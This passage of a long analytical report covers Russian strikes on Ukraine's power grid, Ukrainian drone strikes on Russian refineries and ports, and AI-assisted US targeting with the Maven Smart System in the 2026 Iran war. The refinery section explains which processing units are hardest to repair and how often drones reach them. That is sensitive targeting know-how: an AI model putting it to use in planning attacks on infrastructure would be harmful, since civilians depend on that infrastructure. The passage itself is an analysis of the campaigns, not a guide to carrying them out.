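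| Imports from the EU | 4,436 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 0.5 GW | Limit of 2.45 GW from January 2026 |
| Small generators | Strikes have damaged 7 percent of them, against over half of large plants | About 1.4 GW by February 2026 |
| Batteries | Largest project can supply 0.2 GW for two hours | Too little energy for long shortages |
| Scheduled power cuts | Average of 2.3 GW less demand from January to April 2026 | People and factories go without |

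Rationing appears to have helped balance the grid about as much as imports could at their maximum. It is also the least popular adaptation and the easiest to mistake for a sign that the others have failed. Olson would have seen it as users giving up inessential uses, but by January 2026 some Ukrainians were going without heating.

Comparing damage rates exaggerates the advantage of small plants over large ones, because Russia aimed mostly at large plants. Still, a drone that destroys a generator supplying one hospital does far less harm than one that disables a power station, so small plants would be poor targets even if Russia found them all.

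Donated transformers helped most when they matched the Soviet design. Lithuania sent two that engineers could install immediately because its grid had used the same voltages. Each can carry about 0.2 GW, roughly 1% of Ukraine's peak winter demand.

Imported electricity enters Ukraine in the west, but the worst shortages are near the front in the east and south, and strikes on substations make it harder to move power there. The connection to the European grid can also fail when Ukraine most needs it, as it did on 31 January 2026, when a fault cut off both Ukraine and Moldova.

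Batteries are much more useful for balancing the grid in the first seconds and minutes after a power station drops out than for adding to total supply. Ukraine's largest battery project stores 400 megawatt-hours, which would cover January's 7 GW shortfall for less than four minutes, even if the batteries could release it that quickly.

New strikes can undo successful repairs. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power station near Kyiv in the spring of 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025. Repair is only worthwhile if the plant runs long enough before the next strike, or if air defence has improved in the meantime.

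### Predictions of surrender

Russian officials made their expectations fairly clear in 2022. That November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the strikes as a consequence of Ukraine's refusal to negotiate, and said its leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. Andrei Gurulyov, a retired general in the Russian parliament, had predicted on state television that sewage would flood Kyiv a week after the city lost all its electricity. Hans Kluge, the World Health Organization's director for Europe, expected two to three million more people to leave their homes that winter in search of warmth and safety, though he did not predict surrender.

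Kyiv did not lose all its power for a week, so Gurulyov's forecast was never tested. Kluge's forecast was wrong, since the UN's migration agency estimated that the number of people displaced within Ukraine fell by about half a million between December 2022 and January 2023. After four years and thousands of strikes, Peskov's hope of a settlement on Russian terms had not come true by December 2026.

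In October 2022, less than two weeks after the first mass strikes on the grid, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians whether to go on fighting even if the shelling of cities continued. About 86 percent said yes, and 10 percent wanted talks even if Ukraine had to make concessions. The institute has also regularly asked whether Ukraine should ever give up territory for peace.

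| Date of survey | Against any territorial concessions |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 87% |
| February 2023 | 87% |
| May 2023 | 84% |
| February 2024 | 65% |
| December 2024 | 51% |

Opinion barely moved during the first winter of blackouts, then fell by 19 points between May 2023 and February 2024, when Russia was attacking the grid least. Ukraine's failed counteroffensive, heavy losses and doubts about Western aid are more likely explanations for that drop. The strikes of 2024 may have contributed to the later decline, but the polls cannot separate their effect from that of Ukraine's other setbacks.

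War-weariness has grown. In Gallup's polls, the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025, when 69 percent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. But wanting negotiations does not mean accepting Russia's terms, and in 2025 about half of Ukrainians still rejected any loss of territory.

Arms production grew during the bombing. Ukrainian officials said the country built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, the year it lost 9 GW, and planned more than four million for 2025. Workers can assemble small drones in scattered workshops that use little electricity, and backup generators can supply much of it. Like North Vietnam in the 1960s, Ukraine also gets many of its weapons from allies whose factories are not being bombed. Heavy industry fared worse, and the IEA attributes much of the fall in electricity demand to factories that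 had closed or been destroyed.

As in wartime Germany, the strikes also draw defences away from the front, because interceptor missiles that protect power stations cannot protect troops. However, the strikes use up missiles that Russia could have fired at airfields or command posts.

### The human cost

The UN recorded more than 2,500 civilian deaths from the war in 2025, most of them in attacks unrelated to electricity. Deaths from cold, failed medical equipment and badly ventilated generators are much harder to count. In June 2026 the UN Human Rights Office reported that the winter's attacks on energy had widely disrupted essential services and made a deadlier phase of the war worse for civilians (UN Ukraine, *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes*, 2026).

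In Kyiv that winter, blackouts also cut off water and heating. After an attack on 20 January, all three districts on the left bank of the Dnipro lost running water. More than 5,500 apartment buildings had no heating during the month. In some buildings water froze in the pipes and burst them, so the heating stayed off even after the electricity came back. The city had installed 136 backup generators, 15 small heat-and-power units and 69 mobile boilers, but these could not replace three large plants that provided 47 percent of its heating capacity. Kharkiv is much closer to the front, but it had decentralised more of its heating and coped better.

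By November 2025 about 160 energy workers had died in the war. Repairs also take longer because crews have to stop during air raid alerts.

A UN commission of inquiry said in March 2023 that the strikes on the grid may amount to crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *Russia's energy grid attacks, torture in Ukraine, could be crimes against humanity* (2023). By late 2026 the commission had accused Russia of such crimes over the energy strikes, h.ua reports.

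### How close the grid is to collapse

Russia would be most likely to cause a nationwide collapse of the electricity system by cutting Ukraine's nuclear plants off from the grid. Ukraine still controls three operating plants, with a combined capacity of 7.7 GW. If Russia had cut them off in mid-January 2026, Ukraine would have had between 3 and 6 GW, depending on imports, to meet demand of 18 GW. To do this, Russia would have to destroy many heavily defended substations at about the same time and then keep hitting them. The November 2022 blackout suggests that Russia can destroy enough substations at once, but engineers quickly restored power.

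A longer collapse would probably require Ukraine to run out of compatible transformers or interceptor missiles, or to lose its connection to the European grid during severe cold. Transformers are a particular worry because Russian strikes are using up the world's dwindling supply of Soviet-type equipment. Ukraine has set up a national reserve, though its size is not public.

Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News in November that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, said in September that Ukraine could produce only about 60 percent of the electricity it needed and would take years to close the gap (Bondarenko 2026, *Произвести можно 60 % от потребности*). Both men describe a lasting shortage more than a sudden nationwide failure. Danylyuk thinks Russia is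 aiming for "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization", which it could achieve without blacking out the whole country. A large city that loses its heating for weeks in January could become partly uninhabitable while the national grid keeps running.

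## 2024 to 2026: Ukrainian drones against Russian refineries

While Russia attacked Ukraine's grid, Ukraine sent long-range drones to set fire to Russian refineries. According to Rigzone's *IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*, Kyiv wanted to cut the energy revenue that helps pay for the war and make it harder for Russia to supply fuel to the front. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war is more attacks* (2025) argued that Ukraine should also increase these strikes to counter the pressure on its own power system.

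This campaign comes closer than any earlier one to testing what people now claim for drones. Ukraine relies mainly on cheap weapons that it builds itself and has concentrated many of them on one target system for more than two years. For most of that time, Russia lost much less output than headlines suggested. In November 2026 it lost far more, and refining fell to a level last seen in 1998 and 1999.

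### Which parts of a refinery matter

Crude oil goes first to a primary distillation unit, where a furnace heats it and the vapour rises up a tall column. Heavy fuels condense near the bottom and light ones near the top, which separates naphtha, the raw material for petrol, from kerosene, diesel and heavy fuel oil. All the crude has to pass through this step, so a refinery that loses its only primary unit stops. Cracking units then turn heavy oil into lighter fuels, isomerisation units rearrange molecules to make better petrol, and hydrotreating units remove sulphur.

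Russian refineries tend to have more primary capacity than they need, so the later processing units limit how much fuel they can sell. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, estimates that destroying one of two identical distillation columns would cut a refinery's petrol output by about 30 percent rather than 50. In June 2026 Vakulenko added that primary units are relatively easy to repair, while cracking, isomerisation and hydrotreating units often need imported parts.

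Ukrainian planners told the Financial Times that they now aim at the equipment that is hardest and most expensive to replace, including primary units, catalyst units and compressors. In *Running on empty*, Voloshin (2026) reports this change of tactics and thinks Russia's dependence on sanctioned foreign components slows its repairs. Vakulenko is less sure about this dependence, because Russia makes most of the units itself.

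The drones can hit a particular unit but rarely destroy it, because they need so much fuel to fly a thousand kilometres or more that they can carry only a small warhead. Aris (2026), in *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?*, quotes an analyst who points out that six hits with 50 kilograms of explosive are very different from one hit with 300. Ukraine therefore has to attack the same refineries repeatedly, and by June 2026 it had attacked the one at Ryazan 15 times. Repeated attacks also do some damage that satellite photographs don't show, since emergency repairs and repeated heating and cooling weaken the metal.

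Owners had sometimes made their refineries easier to attack. When the Moscow refinery modernised in 2020, it replaced several processing units with two large ones, very close together. Drones hit one on 12 June 2026 and the other on 18 June. Industry sources expected the refinery to stay shut for at least six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026).

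### How autonomous the drones are

People choose the targets. On 10 July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a new armed forces unit to plan and carry out long-range strikes, and on 26 July he issued an updated list of priority targets.

A refinery doesn't move, so a crew can load its coordinates before launch. A drone that finishes its flight by machine vision is carrying out an autonomous strike, because its software recognises a distillation column in the camera's picture and steers towards it. Most of the Russian drones over Ukraine only follow a preset route, which doesn't count as an autonomous strike. Machine vision would help most near the target, where the defenders may be jamming satellite navigation.

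Reports of the strikes rarely specify which kind of drone got through, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the strikes were autonomous. The campaign is a good test of cheap, long-range precision weapons but a weaker test of autonomy.

Better homing could matter a good deal, because most drones don't reach their targets. Vakulenko reported in June 2026 that Firepoint, whose FP-1 drones attacked Moscow, was making about 100 of them a day and that about 10 percent reached their targets. But homing would save only the drones that jamming sends astray, not those that defenders shoot down.

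### 2025: much capacity offline, little output lost

In 2024 Ukraine hit each refinery with only one drone, which reduced its capacity but left it running, and the fuel market stayed fairly calm (Vakulenko 2025, *Can Russia Weather a Fuel Crisis Caused by Ukrainian Drone Attacks?*). By the summer of 2025 the drones could fly farther and carry more, and Ukraine could repeat its strikes more often. In about three months it attacked at least 16 refineries in more than 30 strikes, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute.

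Some news outlets reported that Russia had lost 38 percent of its refining capacity. Vakulenko traced the number to the 16 refineries that drones hit in August and September, which could process 123 million tonnes of oil a year, out of 327 million for the whole country. Russia would have lost 38 percent only if all 16 had been running at full capacity, every attack had shut the whole plant, and nobody had repaired anything. The Volgograd refinery, which several drones hit on 13 and 14 August, was working fully again by 25 August.

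Russia also had a lot of spare refining capacity. Its refineries process at most 270 million tonnes a year, so at least 17 percent of capacity always stands idle. (Vakulenko puts the share at 22 percent, but his own tonnages give 17.) Under the simple model of offline capacity, with 20 percent offline that autumn, the remaining plant could still process about 262 million tonnes a year, 3 percent less than before. The reported fall in output was 3 to 6 percent. A slightly larger fall than the model predicts makes sense, because some of the idle plant is old equipment that was never dismantled.

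Russia also made almost twice as much diesel as it used and 16 percent more petrol. The government let companies sell petrol of the lower Euro-3 standard as Euro-5, so naphtha that Russia had mostly exported went into petrol for Russian cars.

Shortages still occurred, but most drivers outside Crimea hardly noticed them. In a survey reported in The Moscow Times' *Did Russia Really Have a Gasoline Crisis?* (2025), 61 percent of respondents in Crimea had faced limits on purchases and 40 percent had faced unusual queues, though the sample there was small. The other regions with shortages were mostly those where seasonal travel had risen.

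By late 2025 Ukraine was attacking some refineries every two or three weeks, often before crews had finished repairs, according to Kpler (2025), an energy data company. The crews still kept up with the damage. Refining was back above 5.3 million barrels a day by 20–26 November, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in MNI's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes on Russian Refinery Tracker* (2025).

### 2026: ports first, then refineries

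Ukraine paused the strikes in January 2026 and resumed them in mid-March, first against oil ports. The strikes stopped shipments from the Baltic port of Ust-Luga for two weeks, and in the worst two weeks half as many loaded tankers as usual left Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports. But the drones mostly hit storage tanks. At Ust-Luga they hit 16 of 54 tanks and severely damaged five. By the second half of April, Russia was shipping about 3.8 million barrels a day, half a million more than its average for 2023 to 2025.

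Tuapse, Russia's fourth-largest port for oil product exports before the invasion, did not recover. Ukraine has attacked the Black Sea port steadily since May, and it has loaded no products since August, according to Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. Product exports from Novorossiysk in October were also about 80 percent lower than a year earlier. Ports, like refineries, seem to recover quickly unless the attacker keeps returning.

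Ukraine switched to striking refineries in April. The table's estimates of how much crude oil Russia refined come from Kpler (2025) for early 2025, Kpler's *Assessing the impact on Russian energy infrastructure from renewed Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025), Kpler's *Ukraine's drone campaign pushes Russian refinery runs to 21-year lows*, Bloomberg, Vakulenko, and the consultancy Rystad, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). On paper, Russia can refine about 6.5 million barrels a day.

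| Period | Million barrels a day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2025 | 5.3 to 5.4 | Before the summer strikes |
| September 2025 | 4.9 | Repeated strikes on 16 refineries |
| 20–26 November 2025 | over 5.3 | After repairs |
| End of March 2026 | 5.2 | Ukraine attacking ports |
| Low point, April and May 2026 | 4.5 | 26 attacks on refineries |
| July 2026 | 3.8 | Moscow refinery shut |
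| End of October 2026 | about 5 | After two quieter weeks |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.6 to 2.7 | Near-daily attacks |

Ukraine made 26 attacks on refineries in April and May 2026, the same number as in August and September 2025, but the fall in output grew from 480,000 to 700,000 barrels a day. If refiners were using every working unit at both low points, the capacity out of service had increased by only about a fifth, from 1.65 to 2 million barrels a day. Because there was no spare capacity left to absorb it, this increase directly reduced output, making the loss almost half as large again. Each attack was probably also doing more damage, though the owner of the TANECO refinery in Tatarstan had brought forward expansion work, which accounted for part of the fall.

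In May 2026 several Russian experts still expected the drone strikes to have little effect. Stanislav Mitrakhovich of the Financial University told Forbes that there was "no way to disable large refining facilities for long periods". Drones shut the Moscow refinery less than a month later. In August a strike stopped the refinery at Orsk, where the worst-case estimate for repairs was six months.

Most repairs remained much quicker, and in July Aris (2026) reported in *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* that analysts had begun to describe such a routine. Ryazan, for example, might need two weeks. But a few long repairs can raise the average a great deal. If nine hits in ten take two weeks to repair and the tenth takes six months, the average repair time is about 31 days. At the same rate of attack, the model then gives more than twice as much capacity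 offline as it would if every repair took two weeks. Ukraine could gain more from an occasional crippling hit than from many ordinary ones.

Ukraine also launched more drones. Vakulenko told Albats (2026) in June that it was launching about one and a half times as many as at the start of the year. Some estimates put launches in the first two weeks of August at 350 a day, or about 5,000 in total. Ukraine hit at least 43 facilities of various kinds in those two weeks, which is about 115 drones launched per facility hit. If one in ten got through, as Firepoint's did, an average of about a dozen reached each facility.

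S&P Global counted 26 refineries that drone strikes had shut down between January and July, seven of which had not restarted. By 20 August, 59 Russian regions were rationing fuel. According to Meduza's *Russia is in the grip of a second fuel crisis* (2026), some regions were barely affected, while others were still short of fuel from the previous wave. Russia, which normally exports fuel, was buying it from Belarus, India and Kazakhstan, and President Vladimir Putin spoke of "certain inconveniences".

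The strikes caused casualties as well as economic damage. On 10 August a strike on the industrial zone at Nizhnekamsk, in Tatarstan, killed or injured nearly 100 people.

### November 2026

On 11 October President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire covering energy targets. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. Russian refining, which had averaged about 3.8 million barrels a day in the summer, was back to about 5 million by the end of October. This recovery suggests that crews could repair much of the summer's damage within weeks once strikes eased.

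Then Ukraine began attacking almost daily. *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report of 18 November carried by The Jerusalem Post, estimated that refineries were processing about 400,000 tonnes a day, or 3 million barrels, down from over 700,000 tonnes at the end of October. Strikes had disrupted or halted 15 of the 35 largest refineries. Five days later, Rystad's estimate was even lower, at about half the 30 October level.

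The same Reuters sources said refining had averaged more than 500,000 tonnes a day so far in November, only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. Both figures can be right, because refining had fallen gradually over about three weeks and the average included the higher output at the start of the month.

Kpler estimated that Russian refineries processed 3.2 million barrels a day (about 440,000 tonnes) in November as a whole, down 24 percent from 4.2 million in October (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*). If Kpler's and Reuters's figures are both right, refineries processed about 330,000 tonnes a day after mid-November. That is slightly less than Rystad's estimate for the 23rd, but reasonably close given that the estimates come from different methods.

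Comparing November with October also understates the decline, because refining in October was already more than a fifth below its early 2025 level. The November average was about 40 percent below that level.

The effect reached drivers within weeks. According to Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026), Russia produced 2.5 million tonnes of petrol that month, about 20 percent less than it needed. It also imported 370,000 tonnes of fuel by sea and 130,000 from Belarus, which would have filled most of the gap if it had all been petrol. But the tanker-tracking firm Vortexa estimated that about 44 percent of the fuel arriving by sea was diesel, and the rest did not necessarily arrive where it was needed. The share of filling stations with petrol fell from 90 percent on 10 November to 49 percent on the 29th, according to an app that collects drivers' reports. Drivers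 who can't find petrol are probably more likely to use the app, so the true share may have been higher, but it clearly fell.

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the disagreement about this campaign comes from people using "lost capacity" to mean three different quantities. The first is the nominal capacity of every refinery that drones have hit, including those still working. The second is the capacity that is offline. The third is the fall in output, which is what matters to drivers and armies.

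| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal capacity of refineries hit | 38% | 54% |
| Capacity offline | about 20% | at most 57% |
| Fall in output | 3 to 6% | about 45% since late October |

The 57 percent is all the capacity that was idle in mid-November, when refineries processed 400,000 tonnes a day out of a possible 930,000. It is an upper limit because it includes old plant that is always idle. Even if the true figure was nearer 45 percent, offline capacity had roughly doubled in a year, while the loss of output had grown about tenfold. The model predicts this pattern once a defender has used up its spare capacity. Until about 17 percent of capacity is offline, damage has little effect on Russia beyond repair bills. After that, every further 10 percent of capacity offline cuts output by about 12 percent.

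On 16 November YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026) quoted Zelensky as saying that 55 percent of Russia's refining capacity was out of operation. That figure is close to the nominal capacity of the refineries hit and may also be close to the capacity that was idle, but it does not mean that Russia had lost 55 percent of its fuel.

The same confusion appears in figures from more neutral observers. In July Kpler put "refinery downtime and attacked capacity" at 4.3 million barrels a day, while refineries were still processing 3.8 million. The total, 8.1 million, is well above Russia's nominal refining capacity of 6.5 million, so a good deal of the attacked capacity must have been working.

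Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Russia had already classified most of its oil data, and in late September 2026 a decree classified the remaining public figures on refining (Voloshin 2026, *Hitting diesel*). Analysts now work from satellite images, tanker movements and industry sources. Because the industry sources are anonymous and both governments have reasons to mislead, differences of 5 or 10 percent between estimates mean little.

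### The August debate

Meduza's *Is Russia's fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026) describes an August 2026 debate about the damage between Vakulenko and the economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev, first in writing and then on a talk show. Vakulenko thought refining had fallen by 25 to 28 percent. Shiryaev called this "nonsense" and said the drones had knocked out 65 to 70 percent. He added that optimistic estimates only helped to prolong the war, but that is not evidence that they are wrong.

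Vakulenko's estimate fits the other figures better. Kpler's figure for July was 27 percent below the level of late March. Vakulenko also estimated that monthly petrol output fell from 3.5 million tonnes in March to between 2.25 and 2.65 million in July, a loss of 24 to 36 percent. He argued that if Russia had been making only about a quarter as much petrol as in April, none would have been reaching ordinary drivers.

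Later he checked this without official oil data by using traffic accident figures, since people have fewer accidents when they drive less. The figures suggested that petrol consumption had fallen materially over the summer, but not disastrously.

Shiryaev's figure may have come from counting the capacity that drones had hit. Kpler's 4.3 million barrels is 66 percent of Russia's nominal capacity, which matches Shiryaev's figure, though this could be a coincidence. At its lowest point in November, refining was still about half its normal level.

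In October 2025 Vakulenko compared the refineries to a man who can survive half a dozen punches but recovers more slowly from each one. He did not predict that Russia would be safe, and said the outcome would depend on whether Ukraine could attack more plants, with more drones, more often. Ukraine did all three in 2026. He had also expected Ukraine to have an advantage over the defences, because it can redirect drones to a poorly protected refinery much more easily than Russia can move its air defences.

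The International Energy Agency's forecast was more specific but less accurate. In October 2025 it forecast that Russia would refine just under 5 million barrels a day until June 2026 and then recover towards 5.4 million, according to EnergyNow (2025). Refining rose above that forecast within about six weeks, but by July 2026, when the agency had expected the recovery to begin, it was more than a million barrels a day below the forecast. The agency had called its forecast cautious. It seems to have assumed that the rate of attack and repair times would stay about the same, but both changed.

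Russia could still adapt further, but refineries, like the German synthetic oil plants, are hard to scatter. Refineries have put netting and other covers over vulnerable equipment. Putin has suggested building refineries in the Far East, out of the drones' reach, but that would take years and leave the fuel thousands of kilometres from most drivers. Vakulenko has argued that building many small refineries would not solve the petrol crisis either.

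### Exports and revenue

Refinery strikes encourage Russia to sell the crude oil that its refineries cannot process. Seaborne crude exports in July 2026 were 26 percent higher than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026).

Revenue rose even more, mainly because the war with Iran pushed up the world price. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, calculated that Russia earned $21.1 billion by exporting oil in October, compared with $17.5 billion the month before, as the average price went up from $92 to $103 a barrel. Wickenden found that daily earnings from all fossil fuel exports in October were the highest since December 2022.

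The strikes did reduce sales of refined products, which are usually worth more than the crude they are made from. October's earnings from seaborne oil products were the third-lowest monthly total since the 2022 invasion. Russia also failed that month to supply the more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel it was due to send to American and other markets under a deal Trump and Putin had announced. No Russian diesel had been unloaded at an American port by 12 November, and Russia had extended its ban on most diesel exports until the end of January.

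The Russian budget gained much less from the high prices than the exporters did. The government pays refiners to sell fuel at home for less than they could get abroad, and these "damper payments" grow when world prices rise. Mainly because of them, the budget's oil and gas revenue was 14 percent lower in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Reimbursements in October came to about 580 billion roubles (roughly $7 billion), a third of the month's oil export earnings. The strikes add to this burden indirectly, since a shortage makes it harder for the government to let petrol prices rise.

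Russia's seaborne crude exports were 3.8 million barrels a day in the four weeks to 29 November, slightly less than before, and its oil revenue had fallen to a three-month low, according to Charter'97's *Winter Storms Disrupted Russian Oil Shipments At Key Ports* (2026), a translation of a Bloomberg report. Storms had repeatedly stopped loading at Novorossiysk and at Kozmino in the Far East, so the drones were only part of the cause.

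The Russian economy was weak but not collapsing. It grew by 1 percent in the year to the third quarter, and inflation was 6.9 percent in October. The campaign has so far failed to cut off Russia's income, and the price of oil has affected that income much more than the drones have.

### Fuel for the army

Armies run mainly on diesel, and Russia normally produces far more than it needs. In 2025 it produced about 230,000 tonnes a day and used between 126,000 and 148,000. For most of November 2026, diesel output was more than 35 percent lower than in the same period of 2023. If output in 2023 was close to that of 2025, Russia was producing about 150,000 tonnes a day, barely enough for its own needs.

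This is the closest the campaign has come to threatening the army's fuel, but the army will not be the first to run short, because the government can cut exports and then deliveries to hauliers, shops and farms. Voloshin expects freight and retail to suffer most, and thinks the shortage could become acute in winter because Russia makes little of the diesel that stays liquid at minus 30 degrees. The reported shortages have been at civilian filling stations, and there is little public evidence that Russian units at the front have run out of fuel.

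Six refineries make about half of Russia's diesel, and drones attacked four of them in the first half of November. This is the kind of concentrated target the Tactical School's instructors favored. Diesel supply could fall much further if Ukraine keeps all six out of action at once, which it has not yet done.

### Would it end the war?

Some people expected the refinery strikes to bring quick results. In August *Moskva tone u kaos, šuškanja su sve glasnija* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, quoted a Russian expert who saw a chance to end the war in a couple of weeks and an economist who was reminded of the collapse of the Soviet Union. Fifteen weeks later Russia was still fighting and had stepped up its own strikes on Ukraine's grid. The hope that attacks on refineries would protect Ukrainian power stations has not come true either.

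In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jefferson Burges and John Nagl of the US Army War College compare the campaign with the Allied bombing of Germany. They think Ukraine's approach is logical but will take time. They think Russia will most likely stop only if Ukraine also poses "a legitimate threat on the ground". In this report's terms, they expect the strikes to be decisive in combination at best.

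Their conclusion agrees with the record since 1943, but the comparison with Germany is weaker than it looks. They describe a campaign against Russia's income from oil sales, whereas the Allied campaign against German oil worked by leaving tanks and aircraft without fuel. Germany also had almost nowhere else to get fuel, and it lost nearly all its aviation petrol. Russia has lost about half its refining at worst, can buy fuel from Belarus and India, and has plenty of crude to sell to pay for it. The closest parallel is the race to repair the Leuna plant, where output depended on how long the bombers stayed away.

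Their figures also help explain why Russia can absorb the damage. They put Russian casualties in 2025 at 416,570 and recruitment at about 35,000 men a month, or 420,000 a year. Russia was therefore replacing its losses, mainly by paying recruits about 2 million roubles each. A government that can do this has to stop fighting only when it runs out of money, men or fuel at the front. Refinery strikes that cause petrol queues in Samara bring it to that point slowly, if at all.

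A ground threat would also make the refinery strikes more valuable, as it did in 1944, by forcing the Russian army to burn more fuel, but the front in Ukraine has barely moved for years.

It is too early to judge the effect of November's losses. In Germany, the worst fuel shortages in the armoured divisions came months after production had collapsed. But refineries can also recover quickly, as Russia's did in the quiet fortnight in October, when they regained more than a million barrels a day while Ukraine held back. The present shortage would probably become a military one only if Ukraine kept up nearly daily attacks through the winter and Russia could not find enough fuel abroad.

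## 2025 and 2026: AI-assisted targeting in the wars with Iran

The United States and Israel already had far stronger air forces than Iran. The new element in these wars was software that helped American officers find and approve targets much faster. If slow targeting was the reason earlier bombing campaigns failed to end wars, this campaign should have ended quickly.

### What the Maven system does

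American forces plan strikes with a software platform called the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and its main builder is the data company Palantir. The project's first director, Drew Cukor, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software changes this:

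1. It puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was using 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in the images and draw a yellow box around each one.
3. An officer picks a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
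4. The officer orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Analysts still have to check Maven's labels and an officer still gives the order, so planning a strike with Maven does not make it autonomous.

Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which analysts can question in ordinary English. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war, but officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not create targets directly and instead helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if the officers turned many of those points into targets.

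In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise cannot show how well the team would do against an enemy that hides and moves.

### The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

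President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates differ partly because rebuilding an industry takes much longer than restarting a few centrifuges.

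*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, says the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never opened to inspectors. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

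It also cannot locate Iran's highly enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

In Iraq after 1991, inspectors destroyed more of the nuclear programme than the bombing had. In Iran, the bombing led the government to close the damaged sites to the agency, which made it harder to estimate how far the strikes had set back the programme and to find targets for any later attack. In February 2026, eight months after the strikes, Trump said that Iran had restarted its programme.

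### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That day Trump said the purpose was regime change and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. He also cited the threat of an Iranian nuclear weapon, and had warned about Iran's missiles a few days earlier. American aims later shifted towards a nuclear agreement and reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had blocked in response to the attack.

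O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. One of these strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of 8 April, by which American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The Americans also sank several Iranian warships.

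If the Americans had struck only 100 targets a day, a tenth of the opening rate, hitting 13,000 would have taken 130 days. On that estimate, faster targeting shortened the bombing by about three months. The true effect was probably smaller, because the pace also depends on the number of aircraft and missiles. The pace fell to an average of about 325 targets a day after the first day.

In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Better software had helped the Americans get through the list sooner, but Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He meant that these systems are built to produce as many good targets as possible and do not assess whether hitting them will win the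 war.

### How Iran adapted

Killing Khamenei did not bring down the government, contrary to what Warden's theory of striking leaders would have suggested. Iranian units began firing missiles and drones within hours, because Iran had planned for a decentralised war. On 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Smith argued in April that air power usually needs a partner on the ground to change a regime and that Iran had no organised opposition able to take over, an argument that has held up so far.

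Announcing regime change may also have made Iran's leaders less willing to concede, because it raised the benefit of winning in Pape's formula. Milosevic could give up Kosovo and stay in office, but Iran's leaders had been told the war was meant to remove them.

Iran adapted most effectively by striking back, first at American radars, some of which guided missile defences. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), which carries CBS News reports, quotes a US Army investigation that called the opening attacks on American bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". Defences stopped most of the weapons, but one drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected on 1 March and killed six soldiers.

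Iran also attacked energy facilities in neighbouring countries. Drones struck Qatar's main gas complex, Ras Laffan, on 2 March, and Iran attacked Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery two days later. Qatar shut Ras Laffan down, although satellite images suggested it was undamaged before the shutdown.

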